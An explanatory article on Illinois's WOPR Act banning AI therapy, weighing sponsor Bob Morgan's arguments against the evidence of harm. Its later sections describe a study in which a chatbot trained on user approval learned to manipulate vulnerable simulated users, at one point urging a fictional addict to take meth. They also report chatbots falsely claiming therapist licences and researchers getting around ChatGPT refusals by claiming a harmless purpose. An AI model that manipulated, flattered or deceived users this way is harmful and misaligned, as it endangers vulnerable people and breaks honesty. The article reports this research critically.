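# Bob Morgan's stated reasons for banning AI therapy in Illinois

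## The bill, its sponsor and what the law forbids

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, or WOPR Act, is an Illinois law that bars artificial intelligence (AI) from providing therapy and limits how human therapists may use it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect the same day. State Representative Bob Morgan, a Democrat from Deerfield, filed it as House Bill 1806 in January 2025. The bill chiefly targeted chatbots that companies offer as a source of therapy or mental-health treatment. Morgan argued that these products lack the judgement and accountability that the state expects of a licensed therapist.

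### Morgan and the 2024 hearing

Morgan has represented the 58th District in the Illinois House since January 2019. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bob Morgan (D)* page lists him as Assistant Majority Leader and Floor Whip, and as a health care attorney who was previously general counsel to the state's Department of Public Health. He chairs the House Health Care Licenses Committee, which examined HB 1806.

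In the same session Morgan sponsored HB 35, on insurers' use of AI. It would have stopped health insurers from denying, reducing or ending coverage solely on the output of an AI system, and required that a person with the power to overrule the system review such decisions. Unlike HB 1806, HB 35 met resistance. The reporter Jade Aubrey, in *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care*, listed the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, American Health Insurance Professionals and the ACLU of Illinois as opponents. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 35* (2025), the House passed the bill 79–35 on 9 April 2025. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 2 June, and the bill's history lists no later action.

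On 13 March 2024, a year before these votes, Morgan's committee and the House Insurance Committee held a joint hearing on AI in health care. It was mostly about insurance. The Citizen Newspaper Group's *Health Care Licenses/Insurance Committees Hold Joint Subject Matter Hearing On AI* reports Morgan's warning that companies could use AI to deny coverage and limit patients' access to care. It mentions chatbots only as a way to speed up insurance applications and does not mention therapy.

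Two academic witnesses raised concerns closer to the later bill. Abel Kho, of Northwestern University's medical school, told the committees that "AI algorithms are only as good as the data they are trained on". Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, cautioned against seeing AI as a cheaper substitute for expert medical care. He did not want patients who cannot afford a physician to get a "second-tiered" option.

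The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses therapists and enforces the Act, cited both remarks when Pritzker signed the bill. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) attributes them to "experts", omits that the hearing was about insurance, and puts quotation marks around a line that the newspaper account gives as a paraphrase of Zhao. Both men were talking about medicine in general, so their remarks apply to therapy chatbots only by extension. The hearing is decent evidence that Morgan was thinking about AI in health care well before 2025, but it does little to show that the legislature had looked into AI therapy.

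### Where the bill came from

HB 1806 started with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-Illinois). The chapter called the bill its own "initiative" in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*, and the trade publication BenefitsPRO reported that the chapter had developed it. The chapter also chose the bill's name, WOPR, which is also the name of the supercomputer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that almost starts a nuclear war before concluding that the only winning move is not to play. In a May 2025 NASW-Illinois press release, Kyle Hillman, the chapter's director of legislative affairs, applied that line to replacing licensed therapy with AI.

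The association also supplied some of the bill's factual background. Aubrey reported that Morgan told the House committee the association had received a growing number of reports from users of online therapy services who had not known they were talking to a chatbot. The association has an interest in the bill, which reserves work for the people it represents. That is relevant to weighing the complaint but does not make it false.

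IDFPR's contribution is less clear. In a release, the department called the Act the product of collaboration between itself, lawmakers and NASW-Illinois. Hillman, in the same release, thanked the department for its "pivotal role in advising on a law that strengthens oversight", but did not name any provision that the advice had shaped. When asked on the House floor for the department's position, Morgan replied that it was supportive.

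### From filing to signature

Morgan filed the bill on 27 January 2025 and then rewrote much of it. The introduced text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), had no rule on client consent and no ban on using AI to detect emotions, and it counted physicians and behavioral analysts among the licensed professionals. Two amendments added the rule and the ban and removed both occupations from the list. On 12 March the Health Care Licenses Committee adopted the amendments and approved the bill 14–0, with all ten Democrats and all four Republicans in favor. The dates and votes come from the bill's official history, also in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025).

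The full House passed the bill 105–0 on 7 April, after a debate that takes up about three pages of the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2025). Representative Windhorst asked how the state would enforce the law and who supported it. Morgan named IDFPR and the Illinois State Medical Society as supporters and said he knew of no opposition. Representative Spain asked whether the bill covered AI in insurance claims, and Morgan answered that a different bill would deal with that. No member asked for evidence that therapy chatbots do harm, or what would happen to people who use them because they have no therapist.

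Senator Ram Villivalam, a Chicago Democrat, sponsored the bill in the Senate. The Senate Executive Committee changed the definition of artificial intelligence and approved the bill 13–0 on 15 May, and the full Senate passed it 56–0 on 22 May. Because the Senate had changed the text, the House had to vote again, and it concurred 112–0 on 30 May, with one member voting "present", which counts neither for nor against. Pritzker signed HB 1806 on 1 August, and it became Public Act 104-0054.

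Supporters expected Illinois to be the first state to restrict AI therapy. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, called the statute the first in the nation to do so directly. NASW-Illinois (2025) was more cautious on the day of the signing, calling Illinois "one of the first states" to set such limits.

### Who may offer therapy

Section 20(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, the law's central rule, forbids any individual, corporation or other entity to provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule is primarily about licensing, so it applies to a person who offers therapy without a licence as well as to a chatbot company. In the version Morgan first filed, this rule did not mention AI. The enacted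 version adds that the prohibition extends to services offered "through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence".

The law defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" makes that definition broad. A licensed professional must hold an Illinois licence to provide therapy; a licence from another state does not count. The term covers clinical psychologists, social workers, professional counselors, marriage and family therapists, certain addiction counselors, music therapists, advanced practice psychiatric nurses, and anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

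Because the Act does not count physicians as licensed professionals, its limits on how therapists use AI do not apply to psychiatrists, who are physicians. But Section 20(a) lets only licensed professionals conduct therapy, and a literal reading could therefore bar psychiatrists from offering it. This was very likely unintended, since the State Medical Society supported the bill and nobody raised the point in the House debate.

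The Act also does not address general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use for therapy although their makers do not sell them for that purpose. Because the Act does not define "provide," it is unclear whether the maker of such a chatbot provides therapy when a distressed user turns to it.

### What a therapist may do with AI

Section 20(b) is addressed to licensed professionals, who may not allow AI to do any of the following:

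- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- carry on therapeutic communication with clients itself, whatever form the exchange takes;
- issue treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioral health concerns. This includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist cannot leave that to AI, even if the therapist still makes the diagnosis. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but using AI to detect emotions is illegal even with review.

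Therapists may still use AI for support work, for which they keep full responsibility. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and routine messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to follow a client's progress, and finding outside resources or referrals.

The Act requires consent only when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and must obtain written consent, which the client can later withdraw. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Some summaries overstate this duty. The Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus (2025), for example, announced that a therapist must notify the patient "if AI is used in any way", but the enacted text does not require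 notice when a therapist uses AI to schedule appointments.

### Exemptions and penalties

Section 35 exempts three kinds of help from the whole Act. Religious counselling is exempt if clergy or other religious leaders give it within their religious duties, as explicitly faith-based help, and do not present it as clinical care. Peer support is also exempt, but the definition limits it to "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, which appears to exclude a chatbot presented as a peer. The third exemption, which matters most to software companies, covers self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services".

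NASW-Illinois told its members that this last exemption covers wellness apps with general content, such as meditations and mood trackers, but not apps that offer diagnosis, advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner. This is the chapter's interpretation, since the statute does not mention apps. Critics have also attacked the exemptions on other grounds.

IDFPR may investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The violator has 60 days to pay, and IDFPR's order has the force of a court judgment. The Act creates no criminal offence and gives clients no express right to sue. Morgan told the House that he believed the penalties were identical to those the state already applied to people and businesses that falsely present themselves as licensed.

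### A transcription tool and a therapy app

Suppose a licensed clinical social worker in Chicago wants software to record sessions, transcribe them and draft the notes. Preparing therapy notes is supplementary support, so this use is lawful in principle. Because the software records the session, the social worker must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get written consent. If the client withdraws consent, the recording must stop. The social worker is responsible for everything the software writes, including any statement it wrongly attributes to the client.

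If the vendor adds a feature that labels the client's voice "anxious", the social worker is in breach even if the client agreed to it, because the ban on detecting emotions has no exception for consent. An update that proposes a treatment plan is acceptable as long as the social worker reviews and approves the plan. The social worker may not let the software send the client comforting messages between sessions, because that is therapeutic communication.

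A company that offers Illinois residents an app under the slogan "your AI therapist", with no clinician involved, violates Section 20(a) through the advertisement alone, before anyone has opened the app. Neither the user's consent nor an on-screen notice that the therapist is a machine would make the app legal, since the consent rule applies to licensed professionals who use AI for support work. The self-help exemption does not cover products that purport to offer therapy. Hiring a psychologist to supervise the chatbot would not help, because licensed professionals may not let AI converse therapeutically with clients.

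NASW-Illinois advises that renaming the product a "coach" changes nothing if the service still fits the definition of therapy. The company could probably come within the exemption if it limited the app to breathing exercises and articles about sleep and dropped every claim to treat anyone. Otherwise, it faces penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act does not specify whether IDFPR should count violations by advertisement, user or conversation.

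## Morgan's case in Morgan's own words

Morgan argued for HB 1806 in committee, twice on the House floor, in press statements and in interviews after the signing. His emphasis changed over time. By the time the House first voted, on 7 April 2025, he had argued that AI lacks a clinician's abilities, that some users did not know they were talking to software, and that chatbots were doing licensed work without a licence. After the bill had passed, he claimed for the first time that chatbots had already pushed people towards dangerous behavior. Most of his caveats also came late.

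### What AI cannot do

On 12 March 2025 Morgan told the Health Care Licenses Committee that the risks of AI in mental health care could be life-threatening. Aubrey reported that he said AI cannot exercise ethical judgement, recognise when a person is in crisis, or adapt to "non-verbal cues and emotional tone". He added that these are "all the things that we're training our health care professionals to identify".

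Morgan's argument is that therapy requires these abilities and AI lacks them, so AI should not conduct therapy. This assumes, though Morgan doesn't say so, that every client needs a provider with all of these abilities. That is easier to accept for someone who is suicidal than for someone with mild anxiety about exams. The Act treats both alike, since it covers any service meant to improve a person's mental health.

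The claims about AI also call for different kinds of evidence. Whether software can exercise ethical judgement is partly a philosophical question that no experiment is likely to settle. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot recognises a crisis. Sensitivity to non-verbal cues depends on the product. A chatbot that receives only text cannot see a client's face, but neither can a human who counsels by text message, and software that receives speech at least has access to tone of voice. Morgan called the point "obvious" and, in the remarks Aubrey quoted, cited no test of any product. He did not use the argument in either floor debate.

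### Users who did not know

At the same hearing, Morgan relayed the social workers' reports of users who did not know a chatbot was answering them. On 7 April, according to the Illinois House of Representatives transcript, he told Representative Windhorst that consumers "are not getting the disclosure that these are not, in fact, licensed professionals". He described HB 1806 as "both a disclosure bill but really a protection" for people looking for such services.

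"Disclosure bill" is an odd name for a law that forbids therapy chatbots even with a notice on the screen. If the harm lies in users not knowing what they are dealing with, a clear notice would fix it. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* describes a Utah law that takes this approach, requiring therapy chatbots to remind users that they are machines. Deception is a good reason to regulate therapy chatbots, but Morgan needs one of his other arguments to justify a ban.

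Morgan's favorite word for the problem was "pretending". He used it both for services that let clients believe a human is typing, which the social workers had reported, and for services that are openly presented as software but still called therapists. Nobody mistakes an app sold as "your AI therapist" for a person, so his objection to that app has to rest on the claim that it is a therapist.

### Practising without a licence

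Morgan made that objection when Windhorst asked how the state would enforce the law. He replied that Illinois already acts against people who falsely present themselves as therapists or psychologists, and that the new law would involve "exactly the same kind of enforcement". He compared the chatbot companies to someone who sets up a practice and falsely claims to be a doctor. By his reasoning, the state should stop therapy chatbots because they pose as clinicians without a licence, which it already forbids people to do.

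Morgan repeated this argument on 30 May, when he asked the House to accept the Senate's version and reminded members that the bill dealt with AI "pretending to be behavioral health counselors". The Illinois House of Representatives transcript shows that the rest of the discussion was about the Senate's amendment, which Morgan described as removing the word "systems" from "artificial intelligence systems". Nobody questioned his reasoning. The single "present" vote may have been an accident, since Representative Weber reported a faulty button right afterwards and asked the clerk to record a "yes".

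After the signing, Morgan illustrated the point in IPM Newsroom's *New Illinois law looks to put guardrails on AI in mental health* by imagining a person who opens a store on a corner and falsely claims to be a doctor. Hillman, of NASW-Illinois, had already made almost the same comparison in Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, with a clinical social worker in place of the doctor. In June, in Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez had described a patient with stomach pain who gets a diagnosis from someone only pretending to have medical training. The comparison was common among the bill's supporters, but Morgan had been making the underlying argument since April.

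Morgan's comparison with fake doctors is probably his best argument, because it does not depend on proof of harm. The state does not wait for a fake doctor to injure a patient before closing the practice. But a person can train, pass the examinations and apply for a licence, and Illinois offers software no such route. The argument therefore justifies stopping a chatbot from claiming a professional status it does not have, but it does not show that software should never be able to earn that status.

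Morgan also raised accountability when the bill passed. In a statement that NASW-IL published on 30 May, he objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". A client can seek compensation from a negligent therapist, who may also lose their licence. Morgan's premise is that nobody should provide therapy without being accountable in this way.

The phrase is narrower than it may seem, since a company that escapes malpractice liability can still face a lawsuit. Popular Science mentions a case that a mother brought over her son's suicide and his attachment to a chatbot companion. The Act addresses the lack of accountability that Morgan identified by taking the product off the market, rather than by giving injured clients an express right to sue.

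### From possible harm to "horror stories"

In March, Morgan spoke of risks that "can lead to" life-threatening consequences. In his statement for IDFPR's 4 August press release on the signing, he described harm that had already happened, referring to chatbots giving "dangerous, non-clinical advice when people are in a time of great need".

He went further in a statement to the news site Mashable around the time of the signing, reproduced in *Illinois Representative Bob Morgan Regulates AI Use in Mental Health* by NewDEAL, a network of Democratic officials. Morgan said "we have already heard the horror stories" and that chatbots had pushed people in crisis towards "dangerous, even lethal, behaviors". He added that these people had turned to AI "unknowingly", which connected his claim about harm to his claim about deception. He wrote in *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists*,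 on his campaign website Bob Morgan for Illinois, that such encounters had "sometimes" ended tragically. He did not identify a victim, a product or a date in any of these statements.

The closest Morgan came to a case was on 1 September, a month after the bill became law. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025), he recalled hearing "story after story" of bad advice to people dealing with addiction, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. He gave one example, which he had heard from a therapist, of a chatbot encouraging someone with an addiction to keep using on the grounds that "it felt good in the moment".

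The story is thin evidence. Morgan heard it secondhand at best, and he did not name the chatbot or say whether its maker sold it as therapy. It also resembles the methamphetamine case, in which a chatbot that researchers had built gave similar advice to a fictional former addict. The political blogger Rich Miller presented that case alongside the bill on 6 June, after final passage, in *AI 'therapy' will soon be outlawed here* (Miller, 2025), and IDFPR cited it in its own part of the August release. Morgan did not cite it in any of the statements quoted here. Going by his account, the therapist may have told him about a separate incident or retold the published one.

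According to Marketplace, the social workers first spoke with Morgan less than a year before September 2025, so the conversation came after the 2024 hearing on AI in health care and within a few months of the bill's filing in January. The group that asked for the law therefore also supplied much of what its sponsor knew about the harm. Social workers are well placed to hear such stories because clients confide in them. They are less likely to meet people who used a chatbot, felt better and never looked for a therapist. Their reports are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how often chatbots give dangerous advice.

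*Protect the Future of Mental Health*, NASW-Illinois' appeal for members to lobby legislators, gave more specific examples, citing a 14-year-old boy's suicide and a message from Google's chatbot Gemini telling a user to "please die". Morgan's reference to "lethal" behaviors may allude to cases like these, but he did not name them.

### AI without guardrails

Morgan's earliest argument concerns the speed of AI development. According to StateScoop, he said at the 2024 hearing that AI was "already outpacing the human mind" and would in time outpace "our structures and our systems", particularly in regulation and health care. He did not use this argument in either floor debate on HB 1806, but he returned to it in his statement on the bill's passage. There he said that AI was growing exponentially "without the necessary guardrails in place" and that the bill would "fight back against unregulated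 tech".

In a post on the day of the signing, which Popular Science reproduced, Morgan credited Governor Pritzker with "pausing the unchecked expansion of AI" and putting rules in place "before more harm is done". His statement to Mashable is worded much the same way but limits the pause to mental health care.

Morgan's argument here is that AI is spreading faster than the law can adapt and people get hurt in the meantime, so the state should act now. This is a reason to act soon, but it supports compulsory safety testing or licensing for chatbots just as well as a ban. "Pausing" also suggests that the restriction could one day end, but Morgan did not say what would have to change first.

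### The parallel case for HB 35

Morgan made a similar argument for HB 35, his bill on insurers' use of AI. In an email that Aubrey quoted, he wrote that the stakes in health insurance were too high for "unchecked automation" and appealed to "fairness, accountability, and consumer protection". He also wrote, "This is not about rejecting innovation", referring to HB 35 and the human review of insurance decisions. The closest equivalent for HB 1806, "This bill doesn't block innovation", came from Hillman.

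Morgan had firmer evidence for the insurance bill. He pointed to class actions against large insurers, which Aubrey identified as Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth Group. The lawsuits named companies and described practices that a legislator could look up, though they did not prove his case, and Aubrey noted that five of the seven counts against UnitedHealth had failed. For the therapy bill, he offered the committee reports from an association, with no company named.

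The remedies also differ. HB 35 relied on human review, which HB 1806 accepts for treatment plans but not for therapeutic conversation. Morgan did not explain the difference in these statements, but his committee remarks suggest the reason is that review can come too late in therapy. An insurer can reverse a wrongful denial, even if the delay does damage, whereas a therapist who reads a transcript the next morning cannot undo what a chatbot told a suicidal client overnight.

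On the House floor, Morgan treated AI therapy and insurers' coverage decisions as separate subjects. Representative Spain asked whether HB 1806 addressed AI "functioning in the role of a provider", and Morgan answered, "That's correct." Spain then asked about claim denials and prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. Morgan said that HB 1806 did not cover those and that he hoped to bring a different bill to the House "very soon". Spain remarked that such tools had become difficult for providers in Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage, two forms of publicly funded coverage that private insurers run. He did not ask Morgan why AI should stay out of a provider's role.

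### Jobs and access to care

IDFPR wrote in its August release that the Act would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. Morgan, quoted later in the release, spoke of "ensuring access to qualified mental health professionals".

Morgan came closest to the department's claim when he opened the debate on 7 April. He called HB 1806 a "protective act" to ensure that licensed providers "are not getting usurped by those bots". Although that sentence on its own is about protecting providers, he had just complained that AI was getting between people and their health care provider, and he went on to say that he wanted to get people to "the right kind of professionals for the help that they need".

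Morgan's statement on the bill's passage also concerns both patients and providers. He said the behavioral health system "cannot afford to be replaced" by chatbots and that under the bill "providers can continue delivering critical access to care". This implies some concern for the workforce, since providers need clients to continue their work, but he presented that work as a benefit to patients.

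Morgan did not mention jobs or pay in either floor debate, in these press statements, or in the remarks that Marketplace and IPM Newsroom quoted. He opposed replacing clinicians with chatbots and gave the patient's need as his reason.

Other supporters of the bill focused more on the interests of the profession or the economics of care. NASW-Illinois warned its members that "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, Representative Syed made an argument about cost that Morgan did not, attacking companies for "shaving down healthcare expenses" by handing complex care to unlicensed or non-human providers.

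Morgan later acknowledged a difficulty with his own argument about access. He told IPM Newsroom that the need for care was so great that it was "unrealistic" to expect the existing network of licensed professionals to meet it. A ban can ensure that anyone who offers therapy is qualified, but not that they have open appointments. Morgan saw the shortage as a reason for regulation, saying, "That's why we have to have guardrails." A shortage does push people towards chatbots, which makes the safety of chatbots matter more, but it also makes it worse to take one away from someone who has no alternative.

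### The limits Morgan set

Morgan objected to only some mental-health software. In the signing release, he assured residents that they would keep their "relaxation and calming apps", which he called helpful and even "therapeutic". His target was "those trying to prey on our most vulnerable". He also did not object to clinicians using AI for support. In his statement on the bill's passage, he praised it for spelling out what AI "can and cannot be used for", and on his campaign page he accepts AI in nonclinical roles, but "never as a substitute for human care".

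He also told IPM Newsroom that the law was aimed at businesses trying to start therapy chatbots, not at people who turn to ChatGPT for their mental health. That fits the argument about licences, since ChatGPT's maker does not sell it as a therapist. It fits less well with his worry, in the same interview, that people in crisis or with suicidal thoughts increasingly turn to AI on their phones, because a general-purpose chatbot can also give them dangerous advice.

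According to the same report, he described the goal as setting standards for AI in mental health care, not banning companies from using it to help with treatment. This is milder than his post on the day of the signing, which celebrated "my bill banning unregulated AI therapy". The two statements are consistent if he objected only to AI therapy that is unregulated, but the Act as passed gives companies no way to get a chatbot approved as a therapist.

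In February 2026 Morgan proposed a narrow exception. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026) would allow AI-assisted therapy within research programs at academic medical centers. Licensed professionals would take part, each program would need an approved research protocol, and participants would keep their access to standard care. A center or professional that passed off a commercial service as research would face penalties. IDFPR would have to report on the programs to the legislature, and the provisions would expire on 1 January 2030.

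The bill went to the House's Healthcare AI Subcommittee on 16 March 2026. It would bar companies from selling therapy chatbots, but it treats the usefulness of AI in therapy as a question researchers should test. In March 2025, Morgan had told the committee that AI's shortcomings were obvious.

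## The methamphetamine case and the evidence of harm

The most striking example of harm that supporters of HB 1806 cited is a chatbot that told a recovering addict named Pedro to take methamphetamine. IDFPR's release on the signing correctly called Pedro "a fictional former addict", but it credited the discovery to "one news report" and did not mention that researchers had built the chatbot and trained it to win its users' approval. A reader could easily assume that the chatbot was on sale.

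The news report was a Washington Post article about an experiment from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI that runs most chatbots.

### How the researchers produced the advice

AI companies usually pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train it on the ratings. Williams and colleagues studied what would happen if a company trained it on customers' approval instead, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and gave almost no harmful replies in therapy conversations.

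All the users in the experiment were simulated. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 76,800 opening situations for the therapy part, covering twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, drug use and theft. Each consisted of a user's profile and a message asking for help. The chatbot replied once, and a copy of Llama playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then adjusted the chatbot to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

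The instructions to the simulated users explain why. The researchers told the rating model that some users wanted the chatbot to endorse temptations such as overspending. They called these users "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. At first every user was gameable. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the experiment with smaller shares of gameable users. Even when the share was only 2%, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful plans and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart by the character traits in their profiles.

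Pedro comes from a run in which 10% of users were gameable. He is a 45-year-old restaurant owner who lost custody of his children because of his drug use. His profile describes him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance and inclined to take its words as absolute truth. He writes that he has been clean for three days, can barely stay awake at work, and has some meth left in his glove compartment. The chatbot told him "you need a small hit of meth to get through this week" and mistakenly praised him as "an amazing taxi driver".

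The researchers then gave the same chatbot a second Pedro, with the same history and message but two different lines about his personality. This Pedro was willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family and open to other ways of handling stress. The chatbot reversed its advice. It congratulated him on three clean days, challenged the idea that he needed meth to work, and suggested exercise or meditation.

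### How often it happened

Williams and colleagues give no single rate for advice like Pedro's, but two of their side experiments give some idea. In the first, half the users were gameable, and nothing in their profiles or opening messages set them apart, so the chatbot had to identify them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In the second, a dependent user's profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, but only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it.

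These rates are high, but they come from a simulation that rewarded bad advice. The researchers wrote that they wanted to show such behavior could emerge in plausible settings, not to establish how often it occurs in the real world. They also softened their wording slightly between versions of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The 2024 version stated that a model trained this way "will learn" to target a vulnerable 2%, while the conference version (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) stated that it "can learn" to do so.

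The study's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers argue that their result needs only a small minority of real people to reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear, which seems likely enough. In an online summary, *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, they suggest that the number of vulnerable users in the training data probably matters more than their share. If so, a company with millions of customers could have enough vulnerable users even if they were very rare.

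Some press coverage got the safeguards wrong. Live Science's *'Meth is what makes you able to do your job'* made clear that Pedro was fictional, but reported that the researchers recommended continued safety training and using other AI models to filter out harmful conversations. The researchers had tried both and were disappointed. Safety examples did little even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering helped more in the therapy conversations, but in a separate test involving travel and event bookings it replaced outright lies with subtler manipulation.

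### Too late for the votes

The Post article that IDFPR linked is dated 31 May 2025, the day after the House's final vote on HB 1806. The article could therefore have influenced Pritzker's decision to sign the bill, but not the legislature's decision to pass it.

Carroll (2024) told Pedro's story in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk given on 25 October 2024, three months before Morgan filed the bill. The paper came out the following month. A legislator who followed AI research could have brought the case to the committee hearing in March. There is no sign that Morgan did, and he did not cite it in his later statements.

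The department and the press, rather than Morgan, cited the methamphetamine case, so it would be unfair to judge his argument by it. It would also be wrong to count the case as evidence that persuaded the legislature.

### The incidents in the social workers' campaign

NASW-Illinois did cite real incidents while lobbying for the bill. The chapter began its appeal to members by warning that companies were marketing chatbots "as clinical mental health providers". It gave two examples of what it called "real-world failures of AI in mental health care", the 14-year-old boy's suicide and Gemini's "please die" message. In the boy's case, it wrote, a chatbot had "reinforced his suicidal thoughts instead of helping him".

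NASW-Illinois did not name the chatbot in the boy's case, but its description fits a well-known lawsuit. According to Live Science, the suit accuses Character.AI, a companion platform where people talk to invented characters, of driving a teenage user to suicide. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that companies' chatbots encouraged users to withdraw from real relationships and in some cases actively supported suicidal plans. These are the families' allegations, but the campaign page presented one of them as established fact. The accusation should be taken seriously because a boy died, but his death does not establish how much the chatbot contributed.

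Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot. The campaign page omits what the user had been asking about, so it is unclear whether the conversation concerned mental health. The message was appalling in any context, but it is weak evidence about AI therapy.

Neither example, then, involved a product whose main purpose was therapy. Nor did two older cases that Williams and colleagues mention, in which one man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot and a chatbot encouraged another man's wish to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The researchers noted that both platforms were known to train their chatbots on user feedback. They thought this training could explain the first man's conversations but had no way to test that.

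Character.AI complicates the distinction between therapy chatbots and other chatbots, because its users can create characters called "therapist" or "psychiatrist". The Consumer Federation of America chose five of the most-used ones and had an open-ended conversation about mental health with each. Five conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the popularity of these characters shows that a platform can offer a "therapist" without marketing itself as a therapy service.

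The best evidence for Morgan's complaint about "pretending" comes from a similar source, 404 Media's *Instagram AI Studio therapy chatbots lie about being licensed therapists*. A reporter spent weeks talking to therapy characters on Meta's AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. When asked about its credentials, one character claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, gave a licence number, and offered to help the reporter verify it. Most of the others also gave licence numbers and degrees when pressed.

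Nobody came to harm in these conversations, and they are much less shocking than Pedro's, but they are far more relevant to the bill. A false claim to hold a licence is exactly what Morgan compared to a fake doctor's practice, and the reporter found it on a platform open to the public, whereas Pedro's chatbot existed only in a laboratory. It is a pity that the bill's supporters emphasised this kind of evidence so much less.

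### Can AI recognise a crisis?

Morgan told the House committee that AI cannot recognise when a person is in crisis. Taken literally, this is false. The chatbot in the Pedro experiment gave the second Pedro a reasonable answer, which it could hardly have done without detecting the risk of relapse.

The chatbot's answer to the first Pedro is also hard to explain as a failure to notice his addiction. The researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, and those notes included a plan to "avoid mentioning the negative consequences of his addiction". Williams and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. However, the replies also suggest that the chatbot was responding to his vulnerability, since it gave its worst advice to the people most likely to follow it. Better crisis detection would not have helped this Pedro, because training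 had taught the chatbot to exploit his vulnerability.

A 2025 Stanford study led by Jared Moore did find failures in therapy chatbots. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) reports that some showed stigma towards certain mental health conditions and could respond dangerously in crisis scenarios. These findings support a narrower version of Morgan's claim, that people in crisis cannot count on these products. They are also more relevant to the bill than the campaign's examples, because the Act was meant to cover such products.

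PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT about these subjects, it often provided useful information such as a crisis hotline. It also refused some harmful requests, but the researchers could get around a refusal by claiming that the information was for a presentation or a friend. A chatbot may therefore respond to signs of danger by offering a hotline and still provide dangerous information soon afterward.

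By May 2026, concern had shifted to less obvious warning signs. Fortune reported that people may describe dieting in the language of wellness, present conspiracy beliefs as curiosity, or mention hopelessness only in passing. Cerezo, whom Fortune interviewed, found conversations about eating disorders especially difficult because harmful behavior can sound like ordinary self-improvement. Cerezo said models can struggle with nuance "that a clinician can pick up". Morgan had made a similar point about emotional tone a year earlier, and it is the part of his committee argument that has held up best.

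### Which findings are out of date

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024, and its replies don't show how a leading chatbot would answer Pedro in late 2026. The Stanford results and the ChatGPT test are also dated, since companies have replaced or updated the models involved. Failure rates from these studies describe only the products of that period. Fortune's account is the most recent, but AI companies have released new models since May.

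The Pedro experiment's explanation of the danger should still apply after its example is out of date. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama-3-8B. They also expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem lies in what the training rewards. A more capable model is not automatically safer if its maker still rewards it for pleasing people.

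Some evidence suggests that this also happens outside the laboratory. Live Science notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that constantly flattered users. Flattery is much milder than advice to take methamphetamine, but it is what one would expect from training that puts too much weight on approval.

### How common the harm is

When Illinois passed its law, nobody had a reliable figure for how often chatbots caused harm. In August 2025, two weeks after the signing, Psychiatric Times (2025) published a review of chatbots' harmful effects, based on a search of academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025. The reviewers found a wide range of problems in real life and in deliberate stress tests. They called their evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because no one was systematically monitoring the harm.

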